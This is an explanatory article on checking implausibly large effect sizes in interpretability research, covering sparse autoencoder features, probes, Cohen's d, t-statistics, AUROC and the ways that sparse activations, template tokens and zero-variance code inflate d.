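# Checking implausibly large effect sizes in interpretability results

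## How feature activations are compared

Interpretability researchers study what a neural network computes between its input and its output. One of their most common methods is to collect texts that show some property, such as dishonesty, and texts that lack it, run both sets through a language model, and check whether some internal quantity is larger on the first set. If it is, that quantity may be the model's representation of the property. In most such comparisons, the values for the two sets overlap a good deal. Sometimes they barely overlap, and the researcher then has to find out what the quantity measures.

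### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most open models. Each layer computes an update to every vector and adds it on. A token's vector at a given depth is therefore a running total of what the layers so far have contributed, usually called the residual stream. A text of 64 tokens has 64 vectors at every layer.

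In models that generate text, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The tenth token's vector can depend on the first ten tokens but not on any that follow, so only the last token's vector depends on the whole text.

The individual numbers in these vectors are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this difficulty as polysemanticity, which means that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. This probably happens because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are lists of numbers as long as the vector. To read a vector along a direction, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. They take the sum as the strength of whatever the direction stands for.

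### Features and probes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds such directions without any labels. Researchers train it separately from the language model, on a large collection of the model's activations. Its first half, the encoder, turns a vector x into a long list of feature values, each of the form

f(x) = max(0, w·x + b),

where w is a list of weights and b an offset, both learned for that one feature. The second half, the decoder, holds one fixed direction per feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds up the results to rebuild x. Training penalises the squared error of the rebuilt vector and, at the same time, the total size of the feature values. The second penalty pushes values down, and the max(0, ·) in the encoder lets them land on exactly zero. Shu and colleagues catalogue more than a dozen variants with other training rules, but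 they share the aim of leaving most features at zero on any given token.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features in each SAE had a value above zero. One feature in the largest SAE reached its highest values almost exclusively on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker values on other bridges and monuments. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" did not come from training but from people who looked at the texts on which the feature was strongest.

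To build a probe, by contrast, the researcher labels each text as having the property or lacking it and fits a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, that predicts the label from the activations. The result is again a direction. An even simpler method subtracts the average vector of the negative texts from that of the positive ones and uses the difference. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, fitted several kinds of probes to tell spam from ordinary email and dishonest answers from honest ones. One kind selects the 1,024 SAE features whose averages differ most between the classes and fits a linear classifier on those alone. Because a probe is fitted to the labels of its training texts, it will almost always separate those texts well, so researchers score it on texts held out of the fitting.

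### From two sets of texts to two lists of numbers

Practitioners mostly find the SAE features associated with a behaviour by ranking them. According to *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), they rank features by correlation, by the difference between class averages or by a statistical test for each feature. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a full and fairly typical example of the procedure in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*.

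Ma and colleagues looked for features that respond to reasoning. Their first set of texts was difficult mathematics problems with worked-out chains of thought, and their second was general web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source and cut the inputs to 64 tokens. They ran the texts through several open models, including Google's Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, and read the residual stream at one layer at a time. Researchers read a layer by attaching a hook, a short function that copies the layer's output while the model runs. Ma and colleagues concentrated on middle to late layers because early layers mostly process individual words and the final ones specialise in predicting the next token.

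The SAE for this model has 16,384 features, so each 64-token text yields a table of 64 by 16,384 values, a little over a million in total. To compare texts, a researcher must first reduce each feature's 64 values to one value per text, commonly the maximum over the tokens, the mean over the tokens, or the value at the last token. If a feature has the values 0, 0, 6, 0 and 2 on a five-token text, the maximum is 6, the mean is 1.6 and the last-token value is 2. A researcher who reports only "the activation" could mean any of these.

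The last token is the only position that attends to every other, which is why *Follow the Features* (2026), a method that uses SAE features to choose training examples, uses it. The maximum picks up a signal that appears on only a few tokens, which a mean would dilute. For example, a single value of 6 among 64 tokens gives a mean of about 0.09 if the rest are zero. However, the maximum is also more sensitive to outliers, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes. Ma and colleagues chose the maximum partly because it depends less on the length of a text and on how often the same cue recurs. It still depends somewhat on length. If a feature fired independently on 1% of tokens, the chance of a maximum above zero would be 47% for a text of 64 tokens and 99% for a text of 500. It therefore helps that Ma and colleagues cut the texts in both sets to the same length.

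The choice of reduction rule matters more for some concepts than for others. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 rules across 17 concepts and three models, keeping the texts, the layer and the method of finding a direction fixed. It measured separation by AUROC, which runs from 0.5 for none to 1 for complete. The best rule averaged 0.780 and the last token 0.764. The gap is small, but the average includes concepts on which every rule does well and others on which every rule is near chance. On concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule led by 0.04 to 0.11. No simple rule is best for every concept. In *Measuring Concept Content*, which scored company-related texts on environmental, social and governance themes, the last token did best on the environmental theme and the maximum did best on the other two.

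A direction fitted under one reduction rule also works poorly under another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports an experiment that fitted directions at the last token, then applied them to every token and kept the maximum. The separation got worse for every concept and model tested, because the mean and spread of activations at other positions differ from those at the last token. The effect size for a feature or a probe therefore depends on the reduction rule, and two effect sizes are comparable only if they were computed under the same rule.

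After the reduction, a feature has 1,000 numbers for the reasoning texts and 1,000 for the web texts. The remaining step is to compare these two lists.

### Cohen's d, the t-statistic and AUROC

The obvious comparison is the difference between the two averages. It has a defect that Tyagi and Heimersheim point out in their own selection rule: SAE features do not share a scale, so a feature with large values and poor separation can beat a feature with small values and good separation. Cohen's d removes the scale. It divides the difference between the means by the typical spread within the groups:

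d = (m1 − m2) / s,

s = sqrt( ((n1 − 1)·s1² + (n2 − 1)·s2²) / (n1 + n2 − 2) ).

Here m1 and m2 are the group means, s1 and s2 are the standard deviations, and n1 and n2 are the numbers of texts. The pooled standard deviation, s, is the square root of the average of the two variances, weighted by group size. When d is 1, the group means are one pooled standard deviation apart. Ma and colleagues computed d for each of the 16,384 features and kept the 100 with the highest values as candidates.

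The t-statistic has the same numerator and a different denominator. It divides the difference between the means by its standard error, that is, by the amount the difference would typically vary if one drew new samples of the same size. With a pooled standard deviation the standard error is s·sqrt(1/n1 + 1/n2). Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, states the resulting link as d = t·sqrt(1/n1 + 1/n2), and turned round it becomes

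t = d × sqrt( n1·n2 / (n1 + n2) ).

With two groups of equal size n, t equals d times the square root of n/2. Unlike d, t measures how confidently one can rule out a difference of zero, so it grows as texts are added, even if the groups overlap just as much as before.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, takes its name from a plot. For every possible threshold on the feature's value, the curve shows the share of positive texts above the threshold against the share of negative texts above it. The area under the curve has a much plainer meaning, however. It is the chance that a randomly chosen text from the first group has a higher value than a randomly chosen text from the second, with ties counted as half. To compute it one can go through all n1·n2 pairs:

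AUROC = (pairs in which the first group is higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (n1·n2).

*Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) gives the formula in this form. If three texts have the values 0, 3 and 5 and three others have 0, 0 and 2, the first group's value is higher in six of the nine pairs and tied in two, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Counting each tie as half matters more for SAE features than for most measurements, because a feature can be exactly zero on a large part of both sets. AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so replacing every value with its square root would change d but not AUROC.

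Psychologists call this quantity the common language effect size or the probability of superiority, and medical statisticians call it the c-statistic.

For groups that follow normal distributions with equal variance, AUROC follows directly from d. Draw one text from each group and subtract the second value from the first. The difference is itself normally distributed, with a mean of m1 − m2 and a variance of 2s², because the variances of two independent draws add up. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, and that is

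AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, the share of the curve that lies below a given point. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive the same result and tested it by simulation on values of several shapes. The prediction was worst for log-normal values, which have a long tail on one side. SAE features, with a pile of exact zeros and a tail above it, are no closer to normal, so for them the conversion is a reference point and the AUROC itself has to come from counting pairs.

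### An ordinary result, worked by hand

Suppose a researcher compares 100 texts that have a property with 100 that lack it, and one feature's activation averages 4.6 on the first set and 3.0 on the second. The variances are 4.4 and 3.6, so the standard deviations are about 2.1 and 1.9.

With equal group sizes, the pooled variance is the average of the two variances, 4.0, so the pooled standard deviation is 2.0. Then d = (4.6 − 3.0)/2.0 = 0.8, a large effect by the usual benchmarks in psychology. Multiplying d by sqrt(100 × 100/200) = sqrt(50) ≈ 7.07 gives t ≈ 5.7. The AUROC is Φ(0.8/√2) ≈ Φ(0.566) ≈ 0.71.

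All three numbers describe the same data but leave different impressions. If the feature had no relation to the property, a t of 5.7 would occur by chance less than once in a million comparisons. The AUROC of 0.71 means that about 2,900 of the 10,000 possible pairs of one text from each set are ranked in the wrong order. The activations almost certainly differ between the sets, but the feature would still make a poor detector. With 10,000 texts in each set and the same overlap, d would remain at 0.8 and AUROC at 0.71, but t would rise to 57.

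If the same 200 texts had given a d of 10, with the spread inside each set still at about 2, the averages would be 20 units apart instead of 1.6. The t-statistic would be about 71, and hardly any text in one set would have an activation close to that of a text in the other. A gap that large could come from the property the researcher had in mind, or from the statistic, the feature, the code, or some other difference between the two sets of texts.

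## How large an effect is plausible

### Large t and large d

A t-statistic in the hundreds may be that large mainly because there are many observations. Researchers often count every token as one observation, so 2,500 texts of 64 tokens give 160,000 observations. With that many in each group, t is the effect size d times the square root of 80,000, or about 283 times d. A d of 0.5 then gives a t of about 141, although the two groups overlap heavily. With 100 observations in each group, the same t would mean a d of about 20.

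So before worrying about a large t, one should turn it back into d. In samples this big almost any difference is significant. Wilson, Harris and Wixted (2022), in *Theoretical false positive psychology*, point out that the true difference between two groups may never be exactly zero, because innumerable nuisance factors introduce small effects of no theoretical interest. With 160,000 tokens per group, a nuisance effect of d = 0.02 has a t of 5.7, the same as the d of 0.8 in the worked example with 100 texts per group. Its AUROC is 0.506. (Tokens from one text also resemble each other, so a t that counts them as independent is too large to begin with.)

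A large d is harder to explain away by sampling. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which uses d to compare probe outputs under two conditions, gives the usual approximation for its standard error:

SE = sqrt( (n1 + n2)/(n1·n2) + d²/(2(n1 + n2)) ).

For a d of 10 with ten texts per group, the standard error is 1.64 and the 95% interval runs from about 6.8 to 13.2. The formula is only approximate for samples this small and for values that are far from normally distributed. Still, a d of 10 is very unlikely to be a fluke of sampling, so the remaining question is what separates the two groups.

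### From d to overlap

For normally distributed values with equal variance, the conversion AUROC = Φ(d/√2) gives the following.

| d | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order, per 10,000 | t, 100 texts per group | t, 160,000 tokens per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 4,438 | 1.4 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3,618 | 3.5 | 141 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 2,858 | 5.7 | 226 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 2,398 | 7.1 | 283 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 786 | 14 | 566 |
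| 3 | 0.98 | 169 | 21 | 849 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 2 | 35 | 1,414 |
| 10 | 1.0000 | fewer than one in a trillion | 71 | 2,828 |

AUROC is close to its maximum of 1 at a d of about 5, so an AUROC that rounds to 1.000 could correspond to a d of 4.7 or of 50.

Real activations will depart from the table, but for large d they cannot depart by much. In groups of equal size, the difference between a random value from each still has a mean of d·s and a variance of at most 2s², whether or not the values are normal. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a quantity can fall a given distance below its mean, and here it gives

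AUROC ≥ d² / (d² + 2).

For two groups of equal size, a Cohen's d of 10 implies an AUROC of at least 0.98, whatever the shape of the distributions. The minimum AUROC is 0.93 for a d of 5 and only 0.67 for a d of 2. If a script prints a d of 10 and an AUROC of 0.7 for such groups, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

### Reference values

Psychology's benchmarks put a small effect at 0.2 and a medium one at 0.5, but measured values for SAE features are more useful. In their search for reasoning features, Ma and colleagues averaged d over the 100 highest-scoring features for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. The averages ran from 0.675, for a distilled DeepSeek model on mathematics problems, to 1.043, for Gemma-3-4B-Instruct on general questions. By the conversion above, those are AUROCs of about 0.68 and 0.77. Selecting the top 100 features and drawing the two sets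 of texts from different sources both favoured large values. The distribution also had a long right tail, with single features well above the average. Even so, a d of 10 would be roughly ten times what a strong candidate usually reaches in this kind of comparison.

Human height illustrates how large a given d is. Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, notes that 21-year-old men and women in the Netherlands differ in average height by about 13 cm, a d of 2. With that difference, a random man is taller than a random woman about 92% of the time. For a d of 10 with the same spread, the gap would be 65 cm.

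Lakens brought up height because of a well-known study in which parole boards granted fewer requests the longer they had gone without a break. The effect was also about 2. He argued that if hunger impaired thinking that much, ordinary life would break down every day shortly before lunch. Collins discusses this argument in *The “effect is too large” heuristic* and describes a more ordinary explanation. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before each break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last. On this account, the pattern in the rulings was real, but hunger had little to do with it. Similarly, when an interpretability result shows a very large effect, the two groups often do differ, but in something other than the property they are labeled with.

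A simple classifier trained on counts of words and short phrases can also provide a reference value. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) reports training one to separate good from bad examples of reasoning, which a selected set of SAE features also separated. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts, equivalent to d values of 1.3 and 1.0. A feature that does no better than such a classifier may be detecting only wording.

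Published work on SAEs does include values of d above 5, but the clearest examples compare training runs rather than texts. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports a gap of 41.7 standard deviations between two kinds of SAE in the share of activation variance they could reconstruct. The gap was 8%, measured over three random seeds. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the same measure had a standard deviation of only about 0.001 across seeds, so a difference of 0.01 would be a d of 10. An unremarkable difference can therefore produce an enormous d when the spread is tiny. This could also happen with prompts written from one template, which may vary almost as little as seeds do. For the activations of a single feature, published values this high seem to be rare, perhaps because researchers who see complete separation report it as an AUROC.

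### When near-perfect separation is ordinary

Some features should separate two sets of texts almost completely. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding inputs that activate a chosen feature, gives semicolons and the Danish language as examples of what a rarely active feature might respond to. If a Danish-language feature separates Danish texts from English ones with an AUROC below 0.99, the low value needs explaining. The same is true of a semicolon feature, scored by its maximum activation over tokens, when every text in one set contains a semicolon and no text in the other does.

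How large an effect is plausible for a probe depends on the task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares SAE-based and ordinary probes. The AUROC was 0.995 or more on a spam dataset and about 1.000 on two others, apparently of fake news and clickbait, but stayed between 0.61 and 0.81 on what appears to be a hate-speech dataset. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast within a single procedure. It covers 36 multiple-choice datasets about behaviours such as preferring immediate rewards, each with pairs of prompts that differ only in the final answer ("A" or "B", "Yes" or "No"). All the activations came from layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat, at the answer token. Along the line between the two group means, the groups separated completely in some datasets and overlapped heavily in others, so no single threshold for an implausible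 d would suit all 36.

That experiment also fitted linear classifiers to the 1,000 activations from each dataset and then projected the same activations onto the fitted directions. Almost no overlap remained, even for the datasets that had overlapped before. This is expected on training texts, because each activation has 4,096 numbers, and with fewer examples than dimensions, a linear classifier can nearly always separate two groups completely, even if the labels are random.

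A perfect score on held-out texts is stronger evidence, but it can still have a mundane cause. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B-it 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 matched questions about real ones. They trained a probe on all the questions but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each question. From the fifth layer on, the probe's AUROC was 1.000. One SAE feature fired on 88% of the invented entities and on none of the real ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.94 when ties at zero count as half. But the length of the entity's input vector, before any processing by the model, was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly, so rare strings of letters probably account for part of the separation. Galeone and colleagues doubt that surface features explain all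 of it, because one attention head also distinguished obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. However, obscure names also tend to be rarer strings, so surface features could explain this result too.

It is useful to compare the observed effect with the largest effect that this feature could produce on this kind of text if the proposed explanation were true. An effect's size alone doesn't show that the result is wrong.

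### Maximal positive controls

In social psychology, noise in both the manipulation and the measurement limits how large an effect can reasonably be expected. Hilgard (2021), in *Maximal positive controls*, proposes estimating that limit by running the strongest manipulation available and recording the outcome on the same scale. An indirect or weaker manipulation that appears to produce a larger effect deserves suspicion.

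Hilgard applied the idea to an experiment by Hasan and colleagues, who reported in 2013 that playing violent video games increased aggressive thoughts. By the third day the effect was about 3.5 standard deviations. Hilgard's much more direct manipulation had an effect only about half as large. Hasan and colleagues replied that his control was not maximal, because his participants had watched a clip of a little over two minutes in one session, whereas theirs had played for 20 minutes a day on three days. Their objection shows the method's main weakness, which is that the limit is valid only if no stronger manipulation exists.

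A maximal positive control for a feature is easy to build. If the claim is that a feature responds to dishonesty, the researcher writes texts in which the dishonesty is as blatant as possible, such as one where a speaker announces that he is about to lie, lies, and then states the truth. The researcher cuts these to the same length as the original texts and runs them through the same model, layer and reduction rule. Writing several versions and keeping the one with the highest mean is worthwhile, because the texts that look blatant to a person may not be the ones that activate the feature most.

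The difference in means should be divided by the standard deviation of ordinary, varied texts, because if the blatant texts all resemble each other, their small spread inflates d. If ordinary honest texts have a mean activation of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the blatant texts have a mean of 12, the limit on d is (12 − 3)/2 = 4.5. A d of 10 in the original comparison could then have arisen in two ways. Its dishonest texts may have a mean near 23, far above that of the blatant texts, in which case the feature is responding to something other than dishonesty. Or the difference in means may be at most 9 and the standard deviation at most 0.9, in which case the original texts are much more uniform than ordinary ones.

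In a second kind of control, the researcher ignores the proposed label, finds the tokens on which the feature is strongest, and inserts them into neutral text. Ma and colleagues did this for a different purpose, to test their reasoning features, and the average d per configuration ranged from 0.521 to 1.471. Because of that different purpose, and because the averages include features that need more context than a few tokens, these values are low estimates of the upper limit. Still, inserting the features' strongest tokens produced average effects of about 1, far below 10. Inserting whole passages on which the feature is strongest would be a stricter control.

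### The limit set by faulty labels

Other limits follow from arithmetic alone. *Impossible hypotheses and effect size limits* (van Tilburg and van Tilburg, 2023) shows that the relations among several variables restrict how large an effect between any two of them can be, so some hypothesised effects are impossible. For example, a feature that tracks a property can agree with the labels only as far as the labels agree with the property.

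Suppose a share e of the positive group lacks the property, while the negative group is clean. This happens, for instance, when a researcher instructs a model to lie, labels every answer a lie, and some of the answers are true. Now take a perfect detector, one that gives every text with the property a higher value than any text without it. Draw one text from each group. With probability 1 − e the positive text has the property and wins. With probability e it lacks the property, just like the negative text, and wins half the time. So

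AUROC = (1 − e)·1 + e·½ = 1 − e/2.

A perfect detector scores 0.95 with 10% faulty labels and 0.90 with 20%. If a share g of the negative group also has the property, the score is 1 − (e + g)/2.

There is a matching limit on d. Even if the detector outputs exactly 1 for the property and 0 otherwise, the faulty labels put some zeros into the positive group, which lowers its mean to 1 − e and gives it a variance of e(1 − e). The negative group has no variance. For equal groups the pooled variance is then half of e(1 − e), and

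d = sqrt( 2(1 − e)/e ).

If 10% of the positive labels are wrong, even a perfect detector can reach a d of at most 4.2. At 5%, the limit is 6.2. A d of 10 is possible only if fewer than about 2% are wrong, and few datasets about honesty, sarcasm or intent are labeled that accurately. Any other variation in the detector's output lowers these limits.

Applying the limit requires rereading a random sample of the positive texts. If 8 out of 100 lack the property, the best estimate of the limit is 0.96, but the true error rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%, which puts the limit between about 0.98 and 0.925. The derivation also assumes that the feature treats the mislabelled texts like ordinary negatives. Some of them may come close to having the property, such as an evasive answer that falls short of a lie, and a good detector might rank those above most negatives, which would raise the limit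 a little.

An AUROC clearly above the limit means that the mislabelled texts also score high. The feature or probe is then responding to something that the whole positive group shares whether or not the property is present, such as the instruction, the template or the source. Some deception probes have had AUROCs this high.

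## Why binary and sparse activations inflate Cohen's d

Cohen's d divides by the spread within the groups, so it grows without limit as that spread shrinks, even if the difference in means stays the same. SAE features often have very little spread. Many are exactly zero on most texts, and some have only two typical levels, off and strongly on. *ContextBench* included two-level features because earlier work had described them as particularly high-quality. On-off behaviour isn't a defect, but it can give a good but imperfect detector a d of 10.

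### A feature that is either on or off

Take a feature whose value is 1 if it fires on a text and 0 if it does not. If it fires on a share p1 of the first group and p0 of the second, these firing rates are also the group means. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the mean of the squared values is again p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). For two groups of equal size,

d = (p1 − p0) / sqrt( (p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)) / 2 ).

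Medical researchers call this formula the standardized difference and use it to check whether two groups of patients are alike. *Going back to home to die*, a comparison of patients cared for at home and in hospital, treats any value above 0.1 as a meaningful imbalance. The formula works well for differences of that size.

The AUROC of such a feature is simpler. The first text of a pair has the higher value only if it fires and the second does not, and the pair is tied if both fire or neither does. With ties counted as half, the products of p1 and p0 cancel:

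AUROC = ½ + (p1 − p0)/2.

With 1,000 texts per group, the two formulas give the following values. An exception is a text in the first group on which the feature does not fire, or a text in the second group on which it does.

| p1 | p0 | Exceptions among 2,000 texts | d | t | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 800 | 0.4 | 9 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 500 | 1.2 | 26 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 200 | 2.7 | 60 | 0.90 |
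| 0.99 | 0.01 | 20 | 9.8 | 220 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 2 | 31.6 | 706 | 0.999 |

Between the third row and the last, AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.999 while d grows almost twelvefold. When exceptions are rare, the numerator is close to 1 and the denominator is close to the square root of e, the share of exceptions, so d is roughly 1/√e. Reducing the exceptions from 20 to 2 changes the feature's value on 18 of 2,000 texts and triples d. The feature with a d of 9.8 is wrong on one text in a hundred, but if its values were normally distributed, the same d would mean that about two pairs in a trillion were in the wrong order.

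Cohen's d has no upper bound for a binary feature, because the pooled standard deviation in its denominator goes to zero as exceptions to a perfect split between the groups disappear. With n texts per group and a single exception, the t-statistic is exactly n − 1 and d is close to √(2n). With 1,000 texts per group, the largest finite values are therefore t = 999 and d = 44.7. With no exceptions, both are infinite. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* recommends the standardized difference partly because, unlike t, it is not influenced by sample size. That is true for given firing rates, but the largest finite d still rises with sample size, from 14 with 100 texts per group to 45 with 1,000.

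### When the strength varies

Most SAE features are not strictly binary. They are zero on some texts and have a range of positive values on the rest. If a feature fires on a share p of the texts, and its values when active have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its overall variance is

p·σ² + p(1 − p)·μ².

The first term comes from variation in activation strength, and the second is the on-off variance from before. Suppose the firing rates are 0.99 and 0.01, as in the fourth row of the table, but σ is half of μ in both groups. Then d is 2.7 instead of 9.8. The AUROC is still 0.99, because active values exceed zero whatever their size. Replacing every positive value with 1 before computing d therefore more than triples the effect size here without improving the detector.

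Variation in activation strength also limits d. If a sparse feature fires on every text in one group and on none in the other, d is √2·μ/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its activations in the group where it fires. When σ = μ/2, d is 2.8. For d to reach 10, σ must be at most about 14% of μ. A sparse feature with a d of 10 therefore needs almost perfect separation in firing and almost constant strength, and the reason for that constancy is worth investigating.

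### How the spread disappears

Small spread inflates d outside interpretability too. *Rerouting Connection* (2025), which used computer vision to compare the undeciphered Indus script with other writing systems, obtained values of d up to 8.36 for similarity scores bounded between 0 and 1. It attributes these values partly to standard deviations of about 0.02 to 0.05 within groups, compared with differences in means of about 0.50 to 0.60. (Those ranges would give a d of at least 10, so the spread must have been somewhat larger in the comparison that produced 8.36.) The differences in means were already large, but the small spread made d look extraordinary.

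The activation threshold removes some of the spread in SAE features. Ma and colleagues analyse two common rules. One subtracts a fixed amount from every feature and sets any negative result to zero. The other, Top-K, keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a feature can drop to zero because other features have grown. Under both rules, texts whose values for a feature differed only below the threshold all end up at zero. In their simplified model, a recurring cue such as the word "wait" contributes the same amount to every reasoning text, so its feature has the same value each time. Such a feature would have almost no spread in either group.

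Thresholding does not always raise d, however. Suppose the values before thresholding have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first group, and a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2 in the second. Then d is 10.1. Setting negative values to zero removes nearly all the spread of the second group and raises d to 14.1. But if the means were 3 and −3, with standard deviations of 1, thresholding would lower d from 6 to 4.2, because it would remove half of the difference in means.

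Analysts can also make the values binary themselves. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), one method for comparing two models' responses takes each feature's maximum over a text and records only whether it exceeds zero. It then selects the features whose firing frequencies differ most, which is fine because this doesn't involve dividing by the spread. Cohen's d does, so it can become very large on the same zeros and ones. Suppose a feature fires independently on 5% of tokens in one set and 0.01% in the other. Across individual tokens, d is 0.32. If the tokens are grouped into texts of 64, the feature fires at least once in 96% of texts in the first set and 0.6% in the second, and d rises to 6.6.

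Repeated runs are a less obvious cause. A model's weights are fixed, so the same text should give the same activations every time. The same holds for generated text if the model always picks the most probable next token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that this is only an ideal, because small numerical variations occur in practice, especially on massively parallel hardware. If a researcher runs one honest and one dishonest prompt 50 times each, the feature might average 3.1 on one and 3.3 on the other, with a standard deviation of 0.001 from rounding. That is a d of 200 from a comparison of two prompts. (How many independent observations such data contain is a separate question, but it is certainly not 100.)

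The remaining cause is reading the activation at the wrong token. Chat models receive each prompt inside a template, fixed text that marks where a turn begins and ends. Researchers often read activations at the last token of the prompt, which usually belongs to this template. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) chose that position partly because it is identical in form for every input. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the GLM model's template also appends an opening marker for the model's reasoning, so the final token comes after that marker. These readings are legitimate because the token's vector depends on all the text before it, including the part that varies, even though the token itself is the same for every input.

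At a template token that precedes all the variable text, by contrast, the vector cannot depend on that text, because information only moves from earlier tokens to later ones. The reading is therefore the same for every text in a group, apart from rounding. If both groups share the same opening, their means are also equal, and the feature appears not to distinguish them. If the groups have different system prompts, such as one with an instruction to be honest and one with an instruction to lie, each group has its own constant reading, and d is infinite or extremely large. This separation comes entirely from the two system prompts and not from the 2,000 texts that follow them.

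Counting the distinct values and the share of exact zeros in each group before computing d is enough to find all these cases. A group of 1,000 different texts that has only one distinct value, or values that agree to five digits, needs an explanation first.

### What zero variance does in code

SciPy's t-test divides by the standard error, which is zero when both groups are constant. In the SciPy mailing list thread *Bug t-test for identical means with no variance?*, a user compared ten fives with ten twos and got a t of infinity and a p-value of 0. That result is defensible, but when every value in both groups was 1, the function returned a t of 1.0 and a p-value of 0.34, which look like an ordinary null result.

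In the discussion *Resolving PR 235*, the library's developers disagreed about the right answer. One argued that t should be 0, because identical means are no evidence of a difference, and added that R and Matlab return NaN ("not a number"). Another replied that his version of R stopped with an error. The same data can therefore produce a null result, a missing value or an error, depending on the software.

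Many interpretability scripts avoid the division by zero by adding a small constant to the denominator, often 10⁻⁸. The result is finite, but the constant determines it:

| Values in the two groups | Plain division | 10⁻⁸ added to s | 10⁻⁸ added to s², before the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 1 and all 0 | infinity | 10⁸ | 10⁴ |
| all 5 and all 2 | infinity | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁴ |
| all 5 and all 5 | NaN | 0 | 0 |

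A d near 10⁸ almost always means that both groups are constant. One can easily check this by making the small constant added to the denominator ten times larger. If d falls by a factor of ten, it does not reflect the spread of the data. A d of 10⁴ is harder to interpret, because it can come from either a constant added inside the square root or real rounding noise.

Rounding error can also turn a standard deviation of zero into a tiny positive number, because the computed mean of a thousand identical numbers may differ from them in the last digit. In 32-bit arithmetic, which carries about seven significant digits, d may then come out in the millions.

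These values cause the most trouble when features are ranked by d. A script that computes d for 16,384 features and keeps the top 100 will put every infinite value first. NumPy, which most of this code uses, sorts NaN to the end, so a script that sorts in ascending order and then reverses the list also puts the undefined features at the top. The average d over the selected features is then infinite or undefined. With the small constant, the average is instead in the millions and depends on a few constant features.

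### Rare features and exploding ratios

Researchers who distrust d sometimes compare firing rates by their ratio, but the ratio can be misleadingly large when a feature rarely fires. Suppose a feature fires on 3 of 1,000 texts in the first group and on none of 1,000 in the second. The ratio is infinite, or 300,000 if the script adds 10⁻⁸ to the denominator, while Cohen's d is 0.08, t is 1.7 and the AUROC is 0.5015. Even if the feature were unrelated to the groups, all three firings would fall in the same group about one time in four.

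Ma and colleagues used a frequency ratio as one of their alternative rankings and avoided this problem by adding 0.01 to both rates. The ratio for 3 firings against 0 is then 0.013/0.010, or 1.3, and no feature's ratio can exceed 101. They also required an AUROC of at least 0.6, a d of at least 0.3 and a significant rank test, which would have excluded a feature with only three firings. With these safeguards, the choice of measure made little difference. The top 100 features by d, by AUROC and by frequency ratio overlapped substantially, and the AUROC and frequency-ratio sets both had a mean d of 0.830 and a mean AUROC of 0.667. The measures diverge only when firing rates approach 0 or 1.

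Sparse values can also distort AUROC under their definition. The formula as printed counts only the pairs in which the reasoning text has the strictly higher value and gives no credit for ties. A feature that is inactive on 90% of both groups and unrelated to the difference between them would then have an AUROC of 0.095, which looks like strong separation in the wrong direction. Counting each tie as half gives 0.5. Standard library functions do this, but a hand-written loop may not.

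### What to report instead

For a feature that is mostly on or off, the best summary is the counts, such as 990 of 1,000 against 10 of 1,000. The difference between the two firing rates needs a confidence interval, but the usual one, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, has zero width when the rates are exactly 1 and 0. The Wilson interval for a single rate avoids this by including every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising. For 0 firings in 1,000, it runs from 0 to 0.4%. Newcombe's method combines the two groups' Wilson intervals to give an interval for the difference.

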